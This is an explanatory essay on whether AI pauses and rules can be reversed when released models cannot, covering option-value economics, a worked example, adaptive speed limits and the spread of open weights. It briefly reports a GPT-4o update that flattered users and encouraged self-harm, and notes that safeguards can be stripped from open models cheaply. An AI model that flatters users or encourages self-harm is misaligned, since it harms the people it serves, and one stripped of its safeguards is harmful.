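# Whether AI pauses and regulations can be reversed when development cannot

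## What it means to undo a pause, a rule or a deployment

An AI pause, or moratorium, is a halt to a stated kind of AI development or release that the people who impose it mean to be temporary. The idea became widely known in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop their largest experiments for six months. It returned in June 2026. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argued that the world would benefit from being able to "slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as Scientific American reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones of the day.)

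Supporters of a pause argue that pausing is the safer mistake to make, because a government can lift a pause whenever it likes, after losing some time, but nobody can call back a model once strangers hold copies of it. Warning may also come too late to act on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, holds that the field cannot reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, so the halt has to come before anyone trains such systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would allow a halt to end once there is justified confidence that further development will not cause a catastrophe. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace thinks there is little risk that a stopped field would stay stopped for an extremely long time. Grace argues that people will not forget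 about the technology if it is so good, and that it is odd to trust today's society with the choice so much more than tomorrow's.

Opponents dispute both the claim that a pause can be reversed and the claim that development cannot. They say temporary restraints tend to stay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns of a brief moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban". Matthew Barnett, in a 2023 debate summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, pointed to bans on above-ground nuclear tests and on kinds of genetic engineering that began as temporary measures. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), the pseudonymous writer wolajacy expects lost investment to be a bigger obstacle to restarting than the law. Investment drives AI progress in the short run and investors scare easily, so a pause would probably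 bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding from which the field would struggle to restart. Opponents also argue that developers can correct a technology that people are using, and that they learn how by working with it. Nora Belrose makes a version of this point in *AI pause will likely backfire*, arguing that a pause would leave safety researchers testing their ideas on old, weak models.

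### Weights, training and hosting

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. The model's weights are the numbers that record the strength of each connection between units. Training sets these weights by running an enormous number of examples through the network and adjusting the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Inference is the use of the finished model. When someone types a question, the chips combine it with the weights to compute an answer.

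Training is costly and happens in a few very large buildings, so a government has some chance of detecting and stopping it. Training produces a file of weights that can be copied for almost nothing, and each copy works as well as the original. Control therefore depends on where the file is stored. A hosted model stays on its developer's or a contractor's computers, and users reach it over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download, run and modify the model.

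### Formal and effective reversal

Suppose a government imposes a one-year ban on training runs that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The campaign group PauseAI gives this limit in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, but in *Mitigating pause failures* it asks for a pause with no fixed end date, lasting until developers can prove that they can build AI safely. In the week the ban begins, a company publishes the weights of an existing model. A year later, both decisions look like errors.

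Formal reversal, the legal or official act that ends a rule, a pause or a deployment, is easy in both cases. The ban lapses after a year, and the company can delete its download page in an afternoon. Neither act achieves effective reversal, which is a return to roughly the situation that would have held without the decision. After the company deletes the page, people still have the copies they downloaded. After the ban lapses, some models that companies would have trained do not exist, some engineers have moved to other work, and developers abroad have had a year to advance while the ban was in force. Astral Codex Ten argues that even a six-month pause changes the situation, because hardware keeps improving and countries outside the pause keep working.

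The size limit does not keep its meaning either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the effect of better algorithms at a factor of three a year: each year, developers need a third as many operations to reach a given level of capability. On that estimate, a training run just under the limit at the end of the ban would produce about as good a model as 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have produced at the start. This assumes that research on algorithms continues at its old pace while large runs are illegal, which seems generous. Still, some of the lost ground comes back without anyone lifting anything. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how fast a lab should move, likewise lets the lab catch up after a pause, because computing power grows while it waits. (Whether fast catching up is itself dangerous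 is the problem of overhang, the unused hardware and methods that build up during a pause.)

Three measures help in comparing cases like these: what the undoing costs, how long it takes, and what remains afterwards.

| | Cost of undoing | Time it takes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year ban on large training runs | Nothing for the law, which lapses; money and effort to rebuild teams and restart projects | None after the expiry date for the law; an unknown further period for developers to catch up | The delay itself, and any lead that foreign developers gained |
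| Publication of one model's weights | Very little to delete the official page; no sum would buy back every copy | Hours for the page; no end in sight for the copies | Working copies in unknown hands |

Whether a decision has been effectively reversed depends on how the world compares with what would otherwise have happened. If a company releases a model and a rival would have published an equally capable one four months later anyway, then after four months the release makes little difference to what people can do, even though every copy still exists. Bengio and colleagues make the same comparison when they discuss marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. They also estimate that the best open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. At that pace, the effects of many releases probably do fade in this way. But Bengio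 and colleagues warn that a chain of releases, each only slightly riskier than the last, can add up to a large increase in risk. The argument also doesn't apply to a model with a dangerous ability that nobody else would have published.

### Who can end a restraint

The legal act that ends a restraint depends on its form.

- **A company's own pause** is a developer's decision to stop some of its own work. The same managers can reverse it the next morning. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, favours a version in which the company defines the halt to suit its own teams and resumes training if others do not follow.
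- **An executive order** is an instruction from a head of government to the agencies below. That leader, or the next one, can revoke it with a signature. An American order of June 2026, which Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) describes, set up a voluntary government review of frontier models, lasting up to 30 days, before their wider release.
- **An agency rule** is a binding regulation that a regulator writes under powers from the legislature. The regulator can repeal it, in the United States usually after the same public consultation that adopting it required, and a court can strike it down.
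- **A statute** is a law that a legislature passes. Ending it takes a new vote, unless the text contains an expiry date, as in the example of the one-year ban.
- **A treaty** binds the states that join it. A single state can leave on whatever terms the treaty sets, but ending the whole arrangement takes the agreement of the others.

In Bostrom's view, the risk that a pause becomes permanent grows roughly with its scope. A leading company's pause ends once a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer than it should. A tightly enforced world agreement carries the most risk, because development could not continue anywhere.

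That ranking is about how hard it is to stop pausing. The order can reverse for how hard it is to regain the earlier position. Bostrom estimates that top developers lead one another by only a few months, so a company that paused alone for a year could resume whenever it chose and still never regain its place. States in a treaty that holds would find it much harder to leave, but because they all paused together, their relative positions may be about the same when it ends.

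Opponents of a pause disagree about whether it would end too soon or become permanent. The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy scholars, argues that rival states would not trust each other enough to stop and that nobody could enforce the agreement on a large country that defected. Such a pause would end too soon. Both objections could be right about different restraints, or about one restraint in different places. For example, a national ban might become entrenched at home while development continues abroad. But a single worldwide halt could not both collapse within months and last forever.

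The form of a pause matters for plans that depend on resuming development. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) wants a pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by hard negotiation over an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems set on racing, development would resume, as slowly as the race allows. This plan needs a pause that somebody can end quickly and deliberately. Lifland is responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

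### Who can undo a step of development

Development produces things that range from ideas to habits. Researchers can withdraw a paper that describes how to build or improve a model, but people who have read it still know the method.

A trained model is much easier to undo if the developer has not released its weights. The developer can delete them, and unless someone has stolen a copy, the deletion is close to complete. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025. The developer still knows how to train another model after deleting the first.

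Once a model becomes a hosted service, outsiders depend on it, but the developer keeps control of it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after release, which includes watching for misuse, limiting or revoking access, updating the safeguards and shutting the model down. OpenAI used this power in 2025. Outside evaluation found that its April update of GPT-4o, a hosted model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. This is good evidence that developers can correct AI in use, but only when they host the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published and which users were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could not roll that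 model back in the same way.

Once someone downloads a model's open weights, the developer has none of a host's controls over that copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that there is also no central point from which to observe how people use the copies. A host can give all users a corrected model at once, while a publisher of open weights can only offer one, and users may not switch. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that everything a developer does before an open-weight release matters more because the developer can do little afterwards.

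Chips and data centres, the machines that train and run models, are physically the easiest item here to reverse. An owner can switch them off and back on, and a government can order a shutdown or restrict exports of new chips. Users' reliance on a model is much harder to reverse. It consists of the routines, products and attachments that people build around the model, and no official act creates or removes it. A host can end the service in a day, but users then have to rebuild what depended on it.

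### Degrees of irreversibility

Even publishing a model's weights is partly reversible. Code and model sharing sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual malicious users. A motivated person can still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. A takedown therefore undoes much of the harm expected from a large number of casual users, but almost none of the harm expected from one determined group. A model downloaded three million times a month averages roughly 4,000 downloads an hour, counting repeat downloads by the same users, so at that rate a takedown within the first hour leaves far fewer copies in circulation than one after a month.

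Lifting a pause cannot bring back people who died because it delayed medical advances, just as taking down a published model cannot bring back people who died because of the model. Bostrom, who expects advanced AI to bring cures for disease and ageing if it goes well, notes that about 170,000 people die every day, which comes to 62 million over a one-year ban. Most of those deaths would have happened anyway, and the ban would be responsible only for the ones that delayed AI would have prevented. If it held back medical advances by a full year, and those advances would have prevented one death in a hundred, it would cause about 620,000 deaths. The one-in-a-hundred figure is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true one. The death toll would be smaller if developers caught up within a few months of the ban's end, and zero if the advances were never coming.

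A pause can leave institutions behind, too. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) worries that many versions of international restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development. An inspectorate with authority over the world's data centres might remain after the training limit was lifted. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes independently, still finds the case for "building the brakes" quite strong.

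Both decisions in the example can therefore do permanent damage, so it is a mistake to call only one of them irreversible. They differ in what people can do about the damage once they notice it. A government that sees its ban causing deaths can prevent more by ending the ban, but a company that sees people misusing its published weights has no comparable option and has to hope that defences improve faster than the misuse does. Arguments for caution rely on this difference when they appeal to option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. That appeal is only as strong as the chance that someone with the power to end the ban, and a reason to end it, will do so.

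## The value of waiting when both choices can be hard to undo

In the 1970s, economists studying how to use undeveloped land worked out why keeping a choice open can be valuable. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who wait can still build the road if the forests turn out to be worth little, but once they build it, they can't restore forests that turn out to be precious. Henry proved that planners who replace each uncertain value with its average before comparing options make irreversible choices too often. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed the same idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*.

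Suppose that next year a road will be worth +10 to the public if the forest turns out to be ordinary and −10 if it is precious, with equal chances, while leaving the forest alone is worth 0. A planner who must decide today gains nothing on average by building the road. If the planner can find out first, they will build only if the forest is ordinary, which is worth 10 half of the time. That averages 5, which is 5 more than deciding today, and this difference is the option value.

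Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general rule. Let B(1) be the later benefit if the land is developed and B(0) the later benefit if it is not, and let E stand for the average over everything that might turn out to be true. Then

option value = E[max{B(0), B(1)}] − max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]}

The left-hand term is the average result for a planner who learns the facts and then picks the better use. The right-hand term is the result for a planner who picks one use today and keeps to it. The difference can't be negative, because the informed planner can always make the same choice as the uninformed one. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. But a positive option value isn't enough to justify waiting, since the planner gives up whatever the road would have earned in the meantime.

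According to Fisher, the option to postpone is valuable only if the planner learns by waiting and is still free to act on the information. For an AI pause, this means that people have to learn something relevant during the pause, and that somebody has to lift it if the news is good. The proof covers only the choice between full development and none. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions change when the planner can choose any amount in between, as AI companies usually can.

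### Rules have sunk costs too

The planners in Henry's example can stop waiting at any time, at no cost, but rules often impose costs that repeal can't recover. If a new rule requires a power company to install equipment to clean its smoke, the company doesn't get its money back when the government repeals the rule. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, likewise notes that both the costs of a policy and the benefits at stake can be irreversible.

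*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) models both kinds of irreversibility together. The sunk cost of a policy is a reason to delay it, because the government may learn that it is unnecessary, but the risk of permanent environmental damage is a reason to act before the government knows whether the policy is needed. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both effects, so a government that relies on it can act too early or too late.

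In the model, a pollutant builds up and slowly dissipates, and the yearly harm from each ton changes unpredictably. The government can permanently end all emissions at a time it chooses. In Pindyck's numerical example, it would spend $2 billion to stop 300,000 tons a year. The harm is currently $20 per ton, the discount rate is 4%, and 2% of the pollutant dissipates each year. Under the ordinary rule, the government would act once the harm reached $16, and acting today would bring $2.5 billion in benefits. Pindyck finds that the government should wait until the harm reaches $32. The option to act later is worth about $0.78 billion, more than the $0.5 billion net gain from acting now, because the harm may fall and make the spending pointless.

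More uncertainty strengthens the case for delay. If the harm is twice as volatile, the government should wait until the harm reaches about $60. The case weakens when the damage lasts longer. If the pollutant never dissipated, Pindyck's formula would put the threshold at about $21, barely above the current harm.

Waiting protects the forest in Henry's example because the road is permanent, but it lets pollution continue in Pindyck's, where the permanent act is adopting the rule. The same reasoning can therefore support delaying either AI or a ban on AI, depending on which is harder to reverse.

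Pindyck's main model lets the government act only once. He thought this fairly realistic, because the politics of a major new policy make frequent revision unlikely, but he called it extreme to assume that a government could never revise its rules. A second version allows gradual cuts, but emissions can still only go down, so neither version describes a rule that its makers intend to lift.

Pindyck reports two results by the economist Charles Kolstad that are closer to the case of an AI pause. In a 1992 model, pollution is permanent and people learn over time how much harm it does. If the policy has no sunk costs, faster learning justifies lower emissions at the start, which fits the forest argument. If part of the policy's cost is sunk, uncertainty can favor either higher or lower initial emissions. In later work, Kolstad found that temporary cuts in emissions did better than permanent ones.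 The prospect of learning more therefore supports an AI pause only if the costs of pausing are easier to recover than the damage from deploying, and a temporary pause is more likely to meet that condition than a permanent ban.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up, and serve only to show how these considerations combine. There are two periods. In each period, deploying AI yields a benefit of 10 if AI is safe, which has a probability of 0.8, and a loss of 30 if it is not. Everyone learns the truth after the first period, whether or not anyone deployed. Three quantities describe how hard the choices are to undo:

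- q is the chance that people can undo a bad deployment before the second period.
- r is the chance that the authorities lift a pause if AI turns out to be safe.
- h is the harm that lifting the pause adds, for example through overhang.

Deploying is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 in the first period. In the second period, it gains another 8 on average from the cases where AI is safe and loses 6(1 − q) on average from the cases where AI is unsafe and nobody can undo the deployment. The total is 4 + 6q. A pause earns nothing in the first period and 0.8r(10 − h) in the second, provided that nobody lifts it if AI turns out to be unsafe.

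| Chance of undoing a bad deployment (q) | Chance that a pause is lifted if AI is safe (r) | Harm from lifting it (h) | Value of deploying now | Value of pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 4 | 6.4 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 7 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

If nobody can undo a bad deployment and lifting the pause does no harm, pausing is better whenever r, the chance that the pause ends on time, exceeds 0.5, so even a pause with a 40% risk of becoming permanent would be the better choice. If the chance of undoing a bad deployment, q, is 0.5, r has to exceed 0.875. Once q is above two-thirds, deploying is better even if the pause is certain to end on time. If lifting the pause does cause harm, h, then with q at 0 and r at 0.8, deploying is better when h exceeds 3.75.

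These thresholds depend heavily on the probability that AI is safe. Suppose again that q and h are zero. If the probability is below 0.75, deploying now loses on average, so even a permanent ban would be better. If it is above about 0.86, deploying now is better even when the pause is sure to end. Whether the pause can be reversed affects the choice only between those two values. With a loss of 300 instead of 30, the range shrinks to between roughly 0.968 and 0.984. Someone whose estimate is well outside the range has little reason to care about r, which may explain why arguments over whether pauses become permanent persuade so few people.

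The example favors pausing because it assumes that nobody lifts the pause while AI is still unsafe. If this happens with probability s when AI is unsafe, pausing loses a further 6s. With q and h at zero and r at 0.8, pausing is still the better choice as long as s is below 0.4. A pause can therefore fail by ending too early as well as by never ending, and making it easier to lift may increase both r and s.

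### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

The example also assumes that the truth comes out even if nobody deploys anything. If people learn only by deploying, a pause ends with the same uncertainty as it began. Deploying blindly in the second period is worth 2, so even a pause that is certain to be lifted is worth 2, against 4 for deploying at once. If there is a probability w that people learn the truth during the pause, the pause is worth 2 + 6w, and it comes out ahead once w exceeds one third. (This takes q and h as zero and r as 1. With r at 0.8, w has to exceed one half.)

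Economists who study AI have modelled both learning by waiting and learning by doing. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) places *Regulating transformative technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, among the models in which society learns by waiting, and Joshua Gans's 2025 article on how learning about harms affects the best rate of AI adoption among those in which it learns by doing. If society learns only by waiting, the numbers above favour the pause by 8 to 4. If it learns only by doing, they favour deployment by 4 to 2. The choice therefore depends as much on how much people can learn about a dangerous technology without using it as on whether a pause can be lifted.

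A small trial may do better than either extreme. Suppose people learn only by doing, and a company deploys at a tenth of full scale, expanding in the second period only if AI proves safe. The trial yields 0.2 in the first period. In the second, it gains 8 from the safe cases and loses 0.6 from the unsafe ones, where the small deployment can't be withdrawn. The total is 7.6, nearly as much as a perfect pause achieves when people learn by waiting. Tewari (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* about companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A pilot beats waiting when the skills the company gains from it are worth more than the pilot costs.

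That calculation assumes that a small trial would do a tenth of the harm of full deployment and reveal just as much. The assumption about harm looks reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice to some of its users, but it fails for a model whose weights leak during the trial.

### A speed limit that follows the news

Koh and Sanguanmoo, economists at MIT, build a model with both kinds of learning. In each period, a firm chooses a technology level, meaning how far it has developed or deployed the technology. A higher level helps society if the technology is good and hurts it if the technology is bad, but nobody knows for sure which it is. The level can rise or stay the same but never fall, which corresponds to q = 0 in the worked example. This assumption fits published weights well, but hosted models much less well.

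The firm learns as it raises the level and as time passes, and it always knows at least as much as the regulator. Its interests differ from society's because it may gain disproportionately if things go well, or bear too little of the harm if they go badly, so it accepts gambles that society would refuse.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator can do no better than an adaptive speed limit, even if it could tax the technology, set a permanent ceiling, or do something more complicated. In each period, the regulator sets a cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself using only its own information. The firm can choose any level up to the cap without paying anything. The regulator then updates the cap as new information comes in. In these terms, a pause is a stretch of time during which the cap stays flat.

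According to their first theorem, no policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit, whatever the firm knows and however much it likes risk. The easier half of the proof sets an upper bound. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no policy can do better than the regulator running the technology directly, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The harder half shows that the speed limit always delivers at least as much. Under the limit, the firm can depart from the regulator's plan only by going slower. Because the firm likes risk more than society does, anything that makes it hold back (bad news, or the prospect of learning more soon) would also make society want to hold back.

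The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to its policy. A tax schedule that looks sensible today may look foolish in three years, and a firm that expects the regulator to abandon it can stall or hurry to influence its replacement. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when there are finitely many technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that gives the full guarantee and never becomes worth replacing. The regulator doesn't have to bind itself in advance, because no alternative will later do at least as well in every case it still considers possible and better in some.

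All of this assumes that the regulator can change the cap freely as it learns more. The regulator in the model wants what society wants, and it can raise the cap as soon as it has good reason to. The firm's staff and funding don't change while the cap is flat, and reaching a given level in one jump is no more dangerous than reaching it slowly. In the worked example's terms, r is 1 and h is 0. Critics of pauses dispute this, because they fear that a government will keep restrictions that no longer serve society, or will be unable to remove them. The second theorem doesn't answer that worry, because it shows only that a well-meaning regulator would have no reason to change course. A regulator that knew it might be unable to raise its caps later would probably have to set them higher from the start, for the same reason that a low r favours deployment in the example.

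Koh and Sanguanmoo also describe an extension of the model in which a bad technology can become good over time, as researchers find safeguards and governments adapt their laws, though this is less likely at larger scales. Waiting then allows time for the technology to improve as well as for people to learn about it, and both theorems still hold. This matters for the dispute over w because even a pause that revealed nothing about existing systems could be worth having if safety research made progress in the meantime.

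Koh and Sanguanmoo write that, with hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for an AI pause "seems premature", because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and further scaling has taught people a great deal. The lack of harm is weak evidence against the letter, since deploying turns out well four times in five in the worked example, even in the rows where pausing is the better choice. What people learned from scaling is stronger evidence, because it suggests that pausing in 2023 would have meant giving up a good deal of learning by doing.

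### Policies that aim to keep options open

Some policy proposals try to capture option value without a pause. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while preparing to regulate it well later. It assumes that AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that its military uses will require some government oversight, and that building a competent regulator takes years. On these assumptions, it argues that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, since even a 5% chance that a measure helps would justify its cost many times over.

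Their list of measures includes:

- reports from AI companies to the government, published safety policies and, later, independent audits
- legal protection for employees who report dangers
- government testing of frontier models
- better security for model weights
- much higher pay and faster hiring for technical staff in government
- rules that an agency can update quickly

The last item is meant to make rules easier to revise. Winter and Bullock point to a California bill, SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on an earlier one whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have needed a new law to change the $100 million threshold, whereas an agency could have updated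 its own definition much faster.

Winter and Bullock argue against adopting strict rules early, partly because they expect regulation to be hard to change. They apply the same reasoning to a ban on regulation. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1. Because Congress passes few laws (27 in 2023), Winter and Bullock think it would have been unlikely to reverse such a moratorium or replace the state rules with federal ones. The difficulty of repeal, which opponents of an AI pause cite, can therefore also count against deregulation.

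Winter and Bullock also consider the objection that a government with new tools will find excuses to use them. They accept that this could happen, but answer that reporting and testing are mild powers and that elected officials can supervise the agencies. Another objection is that rules agencies can change quickly leave less room for public consultation. They reply that an unprepared government is more likely to take undemocratic emergency measures. The objection they take most seriously is that officials could use their new capacity to entrench themselves in power, so they leave broader emergency powers off their list. They point to the US government's dispute with Anthropic, in which, in their view, officials were abusing powers meant for use against foreign adversaries and in wartime.

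People who favour a pause have a different objection, which those replies don't answer. The strategy keeps the government's legal options open while companies go on taking steps that can't be undone. A regulator with excellent staff can forbid the next release, but it can't recall a model whose weights a company published the year before. Better security helps prevent theft and lets a company hold back a dangerous model, but it doesn't stop a company that chooses to publish. Winter and Bullock would answer that a moratorium is bad policy and that, as of April 2026, it had no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe. They are probably right that their measures are easier to pass. Most of those measures would also make a later pause work better, since a government can't sensibly impose or lift one without knowing what the models can do.

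RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, has published two strategies of this kind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the Cold War nuclear standoff. They want to discourage conflict over AI by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, without disrupting American progress. The other, "Freedom of Action", is broader. As Clark (2026) summarises it in *Import AI 473*, the United States can't yet tell which approach to superintelligence is best, so it should pay now to keep several available. It would invest in AI safety, ways to monitor leading AI systems at home and abroad, technology for verifying international agreements, modernised security agencies, and emergency plans.

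RAND's paper compares seven possible strategies. They range from leaving AI to the market, through joint development with China, to a verified worldwide halt above set thresholds, and they include hardened settlements for survivors in case everything else fails. The choice among them depends on five unknowns:

- how soon AI becomes too dangerous to be worth its benefits
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist stably
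- whether countries can cooperate on restraint
- whether one country can gain a decisive lead
- whether governments can suppress AI programmes at home or abroad

The strategy would preserve the option of a halt, so it leaves more room for a pause than Winter and Bullock do. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the main lesson is that keeping options open costs a lot of money, and compares current American policy to spending everything on a faster car and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

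Funding the seven strategies may be easier than combining them, because some of them conflict. If the United States spent several years preparing to dominate AI and suppress foreign programmes, China would have less reason to trust it in talks about a joint halt. If it shared its methods with China to develop AI together, it could not take them back if it later wanted a lead. A government can pay for inspectors, tests and verification technology without ruling out many options, but it eventually has to choose between strategies, possibly before the five unknowns are settled.

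## Why published models and known methods cannot be recalled

In the worked example, the case for a pause depended heavily on q, the chance that people can undo a bad deployment. For published weights, that chance falls as copies spread, and a leak in 2023 showed how quickly they can spread.

Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA on 24 February 2023. The largest had 65 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta approved applicants case by case under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a download in which everyone who fetches a file can also pass pieces of it to others. A torrent needs no central server, so there was no single site that Meta could ask to remove it. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted copies or download tools,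 but the torrent kept working. Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer had written software that ran the smaller models on a laptop, and a group at Stanford had turned the smallest one into a chatbot, Alpaca, for less than $600. Stanford soon closed its public demonstration, partly because the content filters were inadequate, but left the data and code online.

In July 2023, Meta published Llama 2, a better model than the leaked original, for anyone to download, and the leaked files lost most of their importance. Nobody could undo the leak, but it probably made little lasting difference to what people could do with AI, unless it helped persuade Meta to publish Llama 2.

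### From one download to many copies

A developer has full control over a model until it publishes it. Mistral, a French AI company, left itself time to reconsider before it published Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk'* that the company opened a hosted preview on 6 October 2026 and planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities. Mistral could have closed the preview if the testers had found something alarming. But it kept training the model during those weeks. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, the model's score on a test of coding work rose from 28% to 41% before the weights came out on 29 October. Anyone who tested the preview at the start therefore tested a weaker model than the one Mistral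 published.

A published model can be downloaded quickly. Amazon published a model called Ergo on 1 December 2026, and TrustList's *Ergo* lists its most compressed version at 626 gigabytes. That fits on an ordinary external drive and downloads in about an hour and a half over a one-gigabit connection. Once people have copies, a takedown by the developer, the hosting site or a government stops only new downloads. The site's records may show which accounts already have the model, which helps a government reach companies with known addresses.

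Other people then repost the model, often in a more convenient form. Unsloth, a community account, republishes models in compressed versions that are easy to modify. It is now the third-largest source of derived models on Hugging Face, according to the site's own count, quoted by Constellation Research. A takedown has to reach every such copy, including those in countries whose governments do not want to help. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, runs its own model-sharing site in China, so an American order to Hugging Face would not remove Qwen from the internet.

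Users can also change a model's behaviour. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about hacking, but this figure applies only to the model as released. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from a recent Chinese open model at a few thousand dollars of computing. The developer can't prevent this after publication. Its best hope is to remove the dangerous skill before release, which is much harder than training a model to refuse.

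Each modified version can become a new model with its own name and copies. In August 2026, Hugging Face, the main hosting site, counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen. People had been adding 180 to 210 a day since January, so at least a quarter of the total was less than eight months old. That same month, Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba, Qwen's developer, put the number at more than 300,000. With counts that differ by a factor of two, a government trying to find every derivative would have a hard time knowing when it had finished.

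Download counts are larger but less informative, since automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly. The model gpt-oss-120b alone had three million monthly downloads. For whole model families, Fortune reports 418 million downloads of Google's open models and 227 million of Meta's in 2026. Even if only one download in a thousand produced a lasting private copy, there would be several hundred thousand such copies.

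Neither the developer nor the hosting site can delete a model copy on a disconnected drive. A government can make possession a crime and search buildings, but it has to know where to look. Such a law would bind companies and universities but would barely affect a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group, whose copies probably matter most.

### Chinese models in American products

Companies that build open models into their products are much easier to reach. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on three companies that use Chinese open-weight models: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in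 the United States, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a commercial contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, therefore cannot stop Airbnb from using it by cancelling a contract or switching off a service.

The committees' chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare US companies' use of Chinese AI models with earlier purchases from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. A House committee warned about both companies in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen warn that if Chinese models become widely used, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of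 Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

The report's foreword takes those figures from the history of telecoms equipment. On AI itself, the chairmen write there that replacing a model's derivatives "can take months of work", and that tracing them is far harder than finding a radio on a tower, because a model can pass into other products under a new name. Both estimates could be right, since one company that knows what it is running might need months, while finding every affected product in the American economy could take years. The chairmen recommend, among other things, learning which models are in use and building an American alternative. Eleven days after the report, Amazon published Ergo, which makes it easier to build that alternative.

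This kind of removal has a limited effect. If Airbnb replaced Qwen tomorrow, American customers would no longer depend on a Chinese model, but everyone else's copies would still work. The chairmen also cite public reports that whoever broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in autumn 2026 used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If they ran the model on private machines, no rule about which software American companies may use would have hindered the attack.

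### Methods spread without the files

Deleting every copy of a model would still leave people who know how to build one. Rivals can learn from a published paper which of many plausible methods worked, so they don't have to try the others. A finished product reveals less, but it proves that the goal can be reached. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, compares this with learning to ride a bicycle. A child who has watched an older sister ride still has to learn how, but won't conclude after a few falls that it can't be done.

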